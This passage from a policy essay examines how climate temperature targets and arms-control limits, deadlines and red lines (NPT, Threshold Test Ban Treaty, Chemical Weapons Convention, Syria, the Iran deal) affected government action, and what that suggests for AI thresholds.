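| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Compared with the outlook before Paris, current policies have cut projected warming by 0.2 to 0.7°C, and pledges would cut it by 0.4 to 0.9°C. If countries also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). UNEP's projection based on net-zero pledges before the Glasgow summit five years earlier was only slightly higher, at 2.2°C (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, 2026).

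Some of the change in these figures did not come from government action. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a third of the improvement in 2025 came from a change in UNEP's method. The outlook worsened in 2026, partly because UNEP revised past emissions upwards and partly because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Dropping the American pledge also made the gap between pledges and policies look smaller, although policies had hardly improved. With revisions this large, an improvement of 0.2°C under current policies would be hard to distinguish from a change in accounting, but an improvement of 0.7°C would be too large to explain that way.

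Emissions have followed a similar pattern. Their growth slowed from about 1.7% a year between 1990 and the mid-2010s to 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Total emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. The timing is consistent with that, but a fall in the price of clean energy could also explain it.

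### Cheaper power and national interests

Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. UNEP knew about the 2°C goal and the pledges countries were bringing to Paris when it made those projections. The size of the error suggests that something else, most likely falling costs, drove much of the growth.

Liebreich's figures for coal allow a rough comparison. Over about a decade, coal's share of electricity fell from 39% to 15% in the United States and from 26% to 10% in the European Union. Both shares fell by about 62%, even though the EU wrote climate neutrality into law and put a price on carbon while American federal policy repeatedly changed direction. Cheap natural gas replaced much of the American coal, so the country's emissions did not fall by the same proportion. Still, much of the shift away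 from coal evidently didn't require a commitment to a temperature target.

Solar power became cheap partly because of government policy. Germany began paying generous guaranteed prices for solar electricity in 2000, and China later supported its panel manufacturers. Governments were concerned about the climate, but they also wanted industry and secure energy. Guterres now appeals to those interests too. CleanTechnica's *Guterres says it's time to switch to clean energy goals* (2026) reports his argument that countries facing geopolitical threats and wanting cheaper electricity must choose renewables.

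UNEP analyzed more than 220 evaluations of government policies and found that those for the electricity sector reduced emissions by an average of 9% compared with what would have happened otherwise. Carbon taxes and emissions trading reduced emissions by 5% to 13%. This shows that policies work once governments adopt them, but a government might have adopted the same carbon tax without a global temperature target.

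When the temperature targets conflicted with governments' other aims, governments usually put those aims first. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal use recovered. Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States are the only members of the G20 group of major economies that have not submitted climate plans for 2035. Only six G20 members are likely to meet their 2030 targets under current policies. India is one of the six, but its target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so it can meet the target while its total emissions rise.

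Governments also kept considerable freedom to set their own net-zero dates. China chose 2060 and India 2070, so for the whole world to reach net zero around 2050, other countries would have to get there earlier, but most rich countries chose 2050. Liebreich points out that this set of dates would suit a 2°C target. Like the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, governments agreed on a collective goal much more easily than they contributed enough to meet it.

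### Laws and judgments built on the number

Global averages can hide cases in which a target changed a decision. Britain's net-zero law is one of the easiest to trace. Britain had been aiming to cut emissions by 80% by 2050. In October 2018, soon after the IPCC published its report, ministers asked their statutory climate advisers whether that was still enough given the Paris Agreement. The advisers worked backwards from the temperature limit and recommended net zero by 2050, which Parliament made law in June 2019.

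Yet the advisers also concluded that net zero would now cost no more than Parliament had accepted for the 80% target in 2008, because clean technology had become cheaper. Two years before the IPCC report appeared, the political scientist Oliver Geden (2016) noted that Britain already planned a zero-emissions target and that Sweden wanted to reach zero by 2045. The temperature limit seems to have determined how much the target was tightened, while cheaper technology made the change affordable.

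Courts have sometimes required larger emissions cuts than governments wanted. In a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The courts based that minimum on IPCC estimates of what rich countries had to do to limit warming to 2°C. The government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam years early to help comply with the order.

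Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the national climate law left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030. The court relied on a national carbon budget that government advisers had calculated from the Paris temperature limits. Within months, Germany moved its climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045 and raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65%. This is probably the best evidence that the temperature limits had an effect of their own, because a court using them made the government strengthen a law it had only recently adopted.

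A global target is harder to apply to a single company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to reduce its net emissions by 45% by 2030, in line with the IPCC's pathway for the world. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because there was no agreed percentage for an individual company. A global target doesn't set each party's share of the cuts, which is usually what the parties disagree about.

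In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the countries' primary agreed target under the Paris Agreement, according to *Climate enters overshoot era and science and policy need to react*, from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. In Paris, governments had promised only to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and the court based its view on their later decisions. Advisory opinions don't bind anyone, though national courts can rely on them. That matters mainly in countries where courts can overrule the government on climate policy, which were often already doing more than most.

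### Is temperature the right thing to measure?

Before the Paris Agreement, the American academics David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in *Ditch the 2°C warming goal* (2014) that the target was effectively unachievable and let politicians pretend to be acting. They also thought surface temperature was a poor measure of the pressure on the climate, because it had barely risen for 16 years while heat built up in the oceans. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" instead, including ocean heat and carbon dioxide concentration.

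Knutti and colleagues disagreed about the measure and considered global temperature the best single quantity for a target, although they accepted that the 2°C target had not brought about the necessary emissions cuts. They thought the debate over the exact number was largely irrelevant, because 1.5°C and 2°C required much the same immediate steps.

Surface temperatures have since risen sharply, but short-term variation still makes the limit awkward to apply. The year 2024 averaged 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, and the three years from 2023 to 2025 averaged 1.48°C. UNEP judges the limit by averages over several decades, and longer-term warming is about 1.4°C. The World Meteorological Organization gave a 75% chance that the average for 2026 to 2030 would exceed 1.5°C, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre. Several years may therefore exceed the limit before scientists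 can say that the world has passed it. Most proposed AI thresholds are far less well defined than a limit on temperature, which thousands of instruments measure every day.

Geden objected to temperature thresholds on political grounds. He wrote that they dominate because scientists like exact figures and politicians like strong symbols, but that history shows they do not automatically lead to action. He preferred a target of zero emissions, which would make it easier to hold governments to account. Citizens can ask whether their country is on course for zero, whereas no country has its own temperature limit. The spread of national net-zero laws suggests that he was right about this, though the temperature limit helped to set the laws' target dates.

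Quagraine, Lynas and Ellis (2026), in *As we breach 1.5°C, we must replace temperature limits with clean-energy targets*, propose another replacement, which measures progress by the growth rate of clean energy minus that of total energy demand. In his answers to critics, *FAQ on 'Clean Energy Shift'*, Lynas (2026) is more conciliatory than that title. He calls temperature targets "useful normative guideposts" but says they make poor short-term indicators, because nobody can tell for decades whether the world has met them.

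The new measure has its own weaknesses, as one of Lynas's examples shows. Suppose the world uses 1,000 units of energy, of which 100 are clean. Clean energy grows by 6% and total demand by 3%, so the measure is 3%, which looks like progress. But clean energy has risen by only 6 units while demand has risen by 30, so fossil fuel use rises from 900 units to 924. With 500 clean units at the start, the same growth rates would keep fossil fuel use level. The measure also leaves out emissions from farming and land use. Governments could therefore meet a target for it and still miss the outcome they care about, a common risk when a target is chosen because it is easier to control.

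Liebreich would keep a temperature target but return to 2°C. He argues that commitment to 1.5°C led to extravagant policies and turned voters against climate action. The IPCC's 2018 report put the carbon price needed by 2030 at up to $225 a tonne for 2°C and up to $6,050 for 1.5°C, though these are the upper ends of wide ranges and exaggerate the typical difference. Liebreich also gives little evidence that the target, rather than inflation or energy prices, caused the backlash. Still, his argument suggests that an overambitious target may do harm even before it is missed.

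### "Twelve years to act"

The IPCC's 2018 report also led to a deadline. On the day of its release, the Guardian ran a headline saying the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. The 12 years ran from 2018 to 2030, the year by which emissions should have fallen by almost half in the IPCC's pathways, and for which most countries had made their Paris pledges. The IPCC did not forecast any particular event for that year. But within months, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change, though she later said she had not meant it literally.

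Myles Allen, one of the scientists who wrote the IPCC report, publicly asked campaigners to stop suggesting that disaster would strike in 2030. Shinichiro Asayama, Geden and colleagues objected more fully in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). They argued that a deadline suggests a sudden disaster, while the harm from warming increases gradually. If the date passes without one, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. If people believe the date, some may give up as it approaches, and others may accept drastic emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC itself to challenge the deadline.

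The history since then supports part of their case. In May 2016, the news site Carbon Brief reported in a headline that five years remained before the world used up the carbon budget for 1.5°C. Ten years later, Lebanon24's *The World Faces Four Decisive Years* (headline translated from Arabic) based a new countdown on UNEP's latest report, which calls for an 18% cut in emissions by 2030. Each of these messages had some basis in a carbon budget or a pathway, but a reader who followed all of them would have seen the final chance pass and then be announced again with different numbers.

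The deadline did attract attention. Liebreich, who dislikes the 1.5°C target, says that Fridays for Future, Extinction Rebellion and other protest movements immediately took up the IPCC's goals, and that politicians, executives and investors then adopted net zero by 2050. In Britain, large protests came a few weeks before the advisers' recommendation and the new law. The deadline may therefore have contributed to that law, but its influence cannot be separated from that of the target, the protests or the IPCC report they all drew on.

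There is little experimental evidence on climate deadlines. The closest large test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 kinds of message and exercise, including alarming information, among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Alarming information most increased people's willingness to share a message about climate change on social media. It also reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting. The test did not involve deadlines, so it can't settle the argument about the 12 years, but it gives reason to doubt that attention is a sign that people will act. The laboratory games suggest that intermediate deadlines can raise contributions for a while, but players knew exactly what they had to give and what would happen if they fell short.

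### After governments missed the limit

Guterres conceded in October 2025 that the world would overshoot 1.5°C. The following week he called a temporary overshoot inevitable in a video message, which Inter Press Service's *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) covered. UNEP formalised the same judgement in its 2026 report. It dropped scenarios with little or no overshoot (less than 0.1°C) and began to measure the gap against a scenario with the lowest overshoot it still considered possible. That scenario has a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

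Countries' most ambitious pledges would leave emissions in 2035 16 billion tonnes above UNEP's new 1.5°C scenario, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the previous one. The change of scenario made the gap more than a third smaller without any cut in emissions. The new path is harder in other ways. Emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 on the old path. It also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to eight years of global emissions, and UNEP is uncertain whether that can be done.

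The world may already be falling behind the new path too. The path assumes stringent cuts from 2025, but UNEP published it in October 2026, after a year in which emissions had stayed roughly level. In *What does exceeding the 1.5°C limit mean* (2026), the environmental group Germanwatch judged it highly likely that the world would also pass 1.7°C. Postponing the start of the cuts keeps a target formally alive and can keep governments negotiating, but with each postponement they learn that they can miss the target without serious consequences.

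Defenders of the 1.5°C target recognise this danger but disagree about how to respond to it. Argus Media reports that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, says the goal remains but the world must now approach it "from above". The research group Climate Analytics fears that talk of overshoot will discourage people. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), it complained that UNEP had said too little about phasing out fossil fuels. Ganti and colleagues want the IPCC to keep 1.5°C at the centre of its next assessment and to establish who was responsible for missing it. One of them, Keywan Riahi, warns that scientists could otherwise end up supporting "target backsliding".

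One way to assign responsibility for missing the 1.5°C limit is to treat the excess emissions as a debt. *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility* (Pelz et al., 2025) estimates how far emissions will have exceeded the 1.5°C budget by the time they reach net zero, and how much of the excess each region will owe. The limit becomes a baseline for deciding who should remove carbon from the air or pay for damage. Courts could use this baseline, but the Paris Agreement contains no automatic penalty for a government that rejects the debt.

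The 1.5°C target therefore remains in use even though it no longer serves the purpose for which governments adopted it, and it does less to unite them. Some advocates now want to bring warming back down to 1.5°C, others want to fall back on 2°C, and others want to measure progress by clean energy instead. In 2015, the two targets allowed people who disagreed about policy to sign the same agreement. Now that the world has missed the stricter target, they are arguing again about what they were trying to achieve. Governments can at least try to lower the temperature again, but there might be no comparable way to undo the breach if several companies had already built an AI system that was supposed to stay unbuilt.

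## What did fixed lines and dates do in arms control?

In arms control, unlike in climate policy, the first state to cross a line may gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. The laboratory games did not include this possibility. Over the past sixty years, governments have set dates, limits and red lines for nuclear and chemical weapons. Many of their private papers are now public, so historians can often tell what officials wanted before a line existed and what they did when someone reached it.

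### A cut-off date in the past

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) uses a fixed date to divide its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). These states promise not to pass their weapons on. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

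The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet arms negotiator, traces this date in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) to an American and Soviet draft of August 1967, when it was already almost eight months past. The date never changed. A future date would have given any government with a bomb programme a reason to hurry. Because the date had passed, every government already knew its status and could not change it by testing. Nardo chose a past year as the baseline for AI training for a similar reason. The rule was also easy to apply, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. South Africa secretly built several bombs, but it never exploded one and later joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

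The cut-off date did not bring the superpowers together. Their main dispute was over an American plan to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and they had tentatively agreed on the core of the treaty by the end of 1966, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The date first appeared in a draft months later. The Soviet Union was determined to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States feared that a nuclear-armed ally could drag it into a war.

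The treaty changed more for other countries. It had 46 members when it took effect in 1970 and 91 by 1975, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, and Timerbaev counted 187 in 1999. West Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland, which all had advanced industries, did not sign on the first day but joined within several years. The treaty was not the only reason for their restraint. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes a State Department analyst's 1968 warning that members could legally come close to a bomb, withdraw and then build one quickly. He thought the United States would have to maintain a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries felt no pressure to do this.

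Some states that wanted to keep the option of a bomb stayed out. India decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers presented their joint draft in March 1968, partly to keep that option open, according to IDSA's *NPT@50*. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty either. Because of the cut-off date, India can join only by giving up its weapons, and it still objects to a treaty that divides states into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", as the Stimson Center's *India and NPT after 50 Years* (2018) explains. The US Congress approved civil nuclear trade with India in 2008 anyway. Setting the cut-off date in the past prevents a race to qualify, but it offers no realistic terms to a state that crosses the line later.

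### The 25-year review

The superpowers wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent. Italy and West Germany wanted a fixed term, and Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, suggested five years. Swiss diplomats argued that nobody could predict where nuclear science would lead. In January 1968 the superpowers offered a compromise. After 25 years, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it would not have the option of ending the treaty.

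At that conference, in May 1995, more than 170 countries extended the treaty indefinitely. The date had given states without nuclear weapons bargaining power. In return for the extension, the nuclear powers reaffirmed their commitment to disarmament and agreed to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

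Once the non-nuclear states had agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they could no longer threaten to refuse an extension. The treaty also gave them few firm commitments to hold the nuclear powers to. It commits members to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date" but sets no deadline, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

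### How 150 kilotons became the limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). No particular danger begins at 150 kilotons. Timerbaev, who took part in the talks, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the number.

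Officials on both sides had first wanted something more complicated. Soviet agencies proposed a sliding scale that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. Soviet diplomats saw that this would require stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a treaty allowing megaton tests would be hard to defend in public. In Washington, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a limit based on seismic magnitude and an annual quota of tests (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). Kissinger (1974) informed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* that President Nixon had decided he could accept a yield limit of at least 100 kilotons.

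The final figure came from haggling. An American official told Timerbaev a decade later that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, but Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had settled on 200. Nixon then asked for 150 at the Moscow summit. By this account, Gromyko protested and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which contains the American minutes, confirms that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted 150 as "a big concession", but it records no quarrel.

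Both militaries could accept the 150-kiloton limit because by the early 1970s they had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. Between 1969 and 1973 the United States had set off seven explosions above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union 18, so the limit did ban tests of a size both had been conducting. But Nixon told his agencies to plan to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons before any limit took effect, and the treaty allowed almost 21 months for this. From then on, according to U.S. State Department records, American policy was to test at design yields up to 150 kilotons.

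Brezhnev had wanted a complete ban, or at least a promise to seek one within four or five years. Nixon replied that naming a date five years away might suggest that they could reach a ban by then, but would also mean delaying it until then. He had other reasons to refuse, including that the United States insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow rejected. Lodal had reminded Kissinger of this before the summit in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Nixon's worry about delay was reasonable, but leaving the date out didn't help either, since negotiators took another 22 years to agree on a ban.

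### Measuring an explosion from another country

At first, neither side could inspect the other's weapons tests, so each estimated yields from seismic waves. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that the geology of the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, adds 0.3 compared with the American site in Nevada. These are round figures close to those that seismologists used. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 150-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 377 kilotons.

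Such estimates led to years of accusations. From 1976 to early 1985, the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about possible breaches and received eight. The Reagan administration called several Soviet tests a "likely violation", and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for differences between the two sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported a year later that statistical studies of the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

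The statistical evidence favours the view that the Soviet Union complied, but it could not settle whether any single test had gone slightly over the limit. *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* points out that officials also had to decide how much doubt to accept and how much a small breach mattered. Nixon had been willing to tolerate two slight, unintended breaches a year. Others used this uncertainty to argue against any further restriction. Van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a complete test ban of exaggerating the weaknesses of seismic monitoring so that the United States could keep testing.

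The two governments finally turned to a method that measures the shock wave close to the explosion, which required them to let each other's experts onto their test sites. They tried it together in 1988. The American explosion was meant to stay within 150 kilotons, but according to a leading Soviet weapons scientist it reached 180 and left a crater. A government could apparently exceed the limit by 20% even when it was trying to comply and its rival's inspectors were present.

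The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification possible. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October. By then both countries had observed the limit for about 14 years without ratifying the treaty, probably because breaking the limit would have gained them little and a large breach would have been obvious.

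Peaceful nuclear explosions took longer to negotiate than the weapons limit, requiring a separate treaty and another year and a half of talks. The Soviet Union used them for purposes such as digging canals and creating underground storage, but any of them could have doubled as a weapons test. Negotiators never found a technical way to tell the two kinds of explosion apart, so they classified them by location. Any explosion at a test site counted as a weapons test. Peaceful explosions had to take place elsewhere, under the same 150-kiloton limit and with foreign observers at the largest projects. These rules made it less useful to hide a weapons test among the peaceful explosions, but did not prevent it.

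### The chemical weapons deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stockpiles. Along the way, they had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction and kept count. Eight countries eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American.

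Russia and the United States, the two largest owners, both missed the 2007 deadline. The convention allowed one extension of up to five years, and they missed that too, although the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile by 2012. Russia had been short of money, while Americans living near the storage sites had opposed incineration and forced the army to develop other methods. The other members did not impose a penalty. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue, provided that the late countries set completion dates, reported on progress and admitted visitors. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline but slightly ahead of its revised date.

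The deadlines seem to have helped even though the two largest owners of chemical weapons missed them. Each missed date led to a new plan that other governments could check. But the United States already wanted to get rid of these weapons. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985, more than a decade before the convention took effect. The task was also unusually well suited to a late finish, because a stockpile is a fixed quantity and each destroyed shell brings the end closer. In contrast, countries that miss a climate target keep adding to the problem, and a developer that misses a deadline for making an AI system safe may keep making the system more powerful.

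Inspectors could count only the chemical weapons that governments declared. Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama told reporters that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculations about using force. He did not say what quantity he meant or what he would do. In June 2013 his administration concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and responded by promising more support to the opposition. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. American officials estimated that it killed more than 1,400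 people, although other estimates were lower.

Obama prepared to strike Syria, but shortly after the British parliament voted against taking part, he decided to ask Congress first. Congress was far from certain to agree. Before it could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in September, and the UN Security Council endorsed a plan to eliminate its arsenal by the middle of 2014. Despite the civil war, the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, a week before the deadline.

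Obama's defenders say this succeeded where air strikes could not have, because bombing might have punished the Syrian government but would have left most of the chemicals in place. Critics reply that the declaration failed at its first task, because Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used the weapons anyway and then escaped punishment. He also kept some of his chemical weapons. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people in April 2017, and OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces had used both sarin and chlorine after joining the convention. President Trump ordered missile strikes in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. The convention's members later suspended some of Syria's rights (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites had been part of his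 chemical weapons programme, far more than he had declared.

Both sides have a point. The red line failed as a deterrent, but it may have helped bring about the threat of force, since a president who had drawn it in public would have found it hard to do nothing after Ghouta. An attack on that scale might also have led to the same threat without a red line. The disarmament that followed also depended on Russia, which wanted to protect its ally from American bombs, and on inspectors who had a treaty and a destruction schedule ready to use.

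### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied much more on measurement. Iran's secret nuclear programme had come to light in 2002, and years of inspections, sanctions and negotiations led to a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is suitable for power stations but well below the roughly 90% used in weapons. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride and to use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment.

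American negotiators chose these limits to raise Iran's "breakout time" from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. Each of Iran's older centrifuges did a little less than one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year. The permitted stockpile would save less than a fifth of the work. With about 840 kilograms of uranium at 3.67%, Iran would have had only about 1,500 units left to do, which the same centrifuges could finish in around four months. The limit on centrifuges would therefore have achieved little without the limit on the stockpile.

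The one-year figure was a political choice, meant to give inspectors time to notice a rush to build a bomb and other governments time to respond. It also helped the two sides compromise. Iran wanted to keep enriching uranium, the United States wanted to keep Iran away from a weapon, and a limit in between let each claim that it had protected what mattered most.

The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, arguing that the deal was too weak and left out Iran's missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, as the IAEA verified, but complied less as the sanctions tightened. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Breakout time had shrunk to weeks or even days.

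That spring, Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. Israel attacked on 13 June, which Trump pointed out was day 61. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the attack partly by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Yet in March, US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the head of the IAEA said in June that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Negotiators had intended breakout time to leave time for diplomacy. Ten years later, Iran's short breakout time became an argument for war, although breakout time doesn't measure whether a government intends to build a weapon.

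The attacks also made the line harder to monitor. Iran restricted the IAEA's inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the highly enriched uranium was.

One date in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did affect when governments acted. A participant that believed Iran had broken the agreement could restore UN sanctions within 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. That power would expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. The expiry date explains why they acted that summer, though they might have acted eventually without it.

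### Did the lines create agreement?

The most important states usually shared an interest before they agreed on a line. The superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons before they wrote the 1967 cut-off, they had little use left for very large tests when they chose 150 kilotons, and the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons when it agreed to a deadline. Choosing a number still helped, because it settled the argument over details and other governments could sign up to it or complain when somebody broke it. The Iran deal comes closest to a case where a line helped create agreement, because the parties still disagreed about the goal and used a measurable margin to reach a compromise. But sanctions had brought Iran into negotiations, and the agreement began to collapse once the United States no longer wanted it.

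Verification made it easier for states to stay in an agreement, but it could not make them want to. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly continued to develop biological weapons, which came to light only through defectors, according to Wasil and colleagues. States have also kept to a limit after inspections ended. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 2023, both it and the United States said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. Each could partly check on the other by satellite, and each had reason to fear a new build-up.

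Enforcement depended heavily on who had crossed the line. Foreign governments bombed Syria and Iran, but nobody punished the United States or Russia for missing the chemical weapons deadlines. This matters for AI because the most advanced developers are in the United States and China. When a great power enforces a red line against a weaker country, that is little evidence that anyone could enforce one against a great power. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a better guide, and it held without an enforcer because neither side badly wanted to cross the line.

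### What carries over to AI

Many researchers doubt that much can be learned about AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and summarises the objections. Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while Hiroshima had made it clear to everyone that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

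Some of these differences weaken the case for thresholds in particular. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, and inspectors can weigh uranium. Some researchers would treat advanced chips like uranium, since companies need large numbers of them to train the most capable systems. Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips but accept that they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also accept that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model, which anyone can then copy. Baker is more hopeful and argues that governments could make verification no harder than what they have managed before if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods early.

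Arms control limits also kept their meaning for longer. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, though weapons laboratories kept designing new warheads beneath the limit. If training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold would permit more capable AI systems each year, because developers could build them with the same amount of computation. Governments would have to keep revising the threshold and renegotiate it each time.

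Hatz argues that the comparison with nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can borrow its vocabulary for rivalry between states, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This defence is reasonable but modest. Hatz's review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so it was likely to find writers who considered the comparison worthwhile. The details may still help with dual-use technology. Hickey, drawing on a later missile treaty, argues that states should make it easier to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Negotiators who could not distinguish peaceful explosions from weapons tests used the cruder solution of regulating where each could take place, and governments could similarly confine the largest training runs to registered data centres.

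The history is less encouraging about timing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, contrast the NPT with a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and why restraint would benefit them all.

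## What did deadlines and alerts do for ozone, Y2K, epidemics and asteroids?

No government stood to gain from a thinner ozone layer, a worldwide computer failure, an epidemic or an asteroid strike. Nuclear limits were hard to negotiate because each side feared that the other would gain an advantage by crossing them, and that fear was mostly absent here. Even so, governments responded very differently to these threats. They phased out ozone-depleting chemicals on a schedule, but most did little for a month after the World Health Organization (WHO) issued its highest alert over COVID-19.

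### Ozone: dates that governments brought forward

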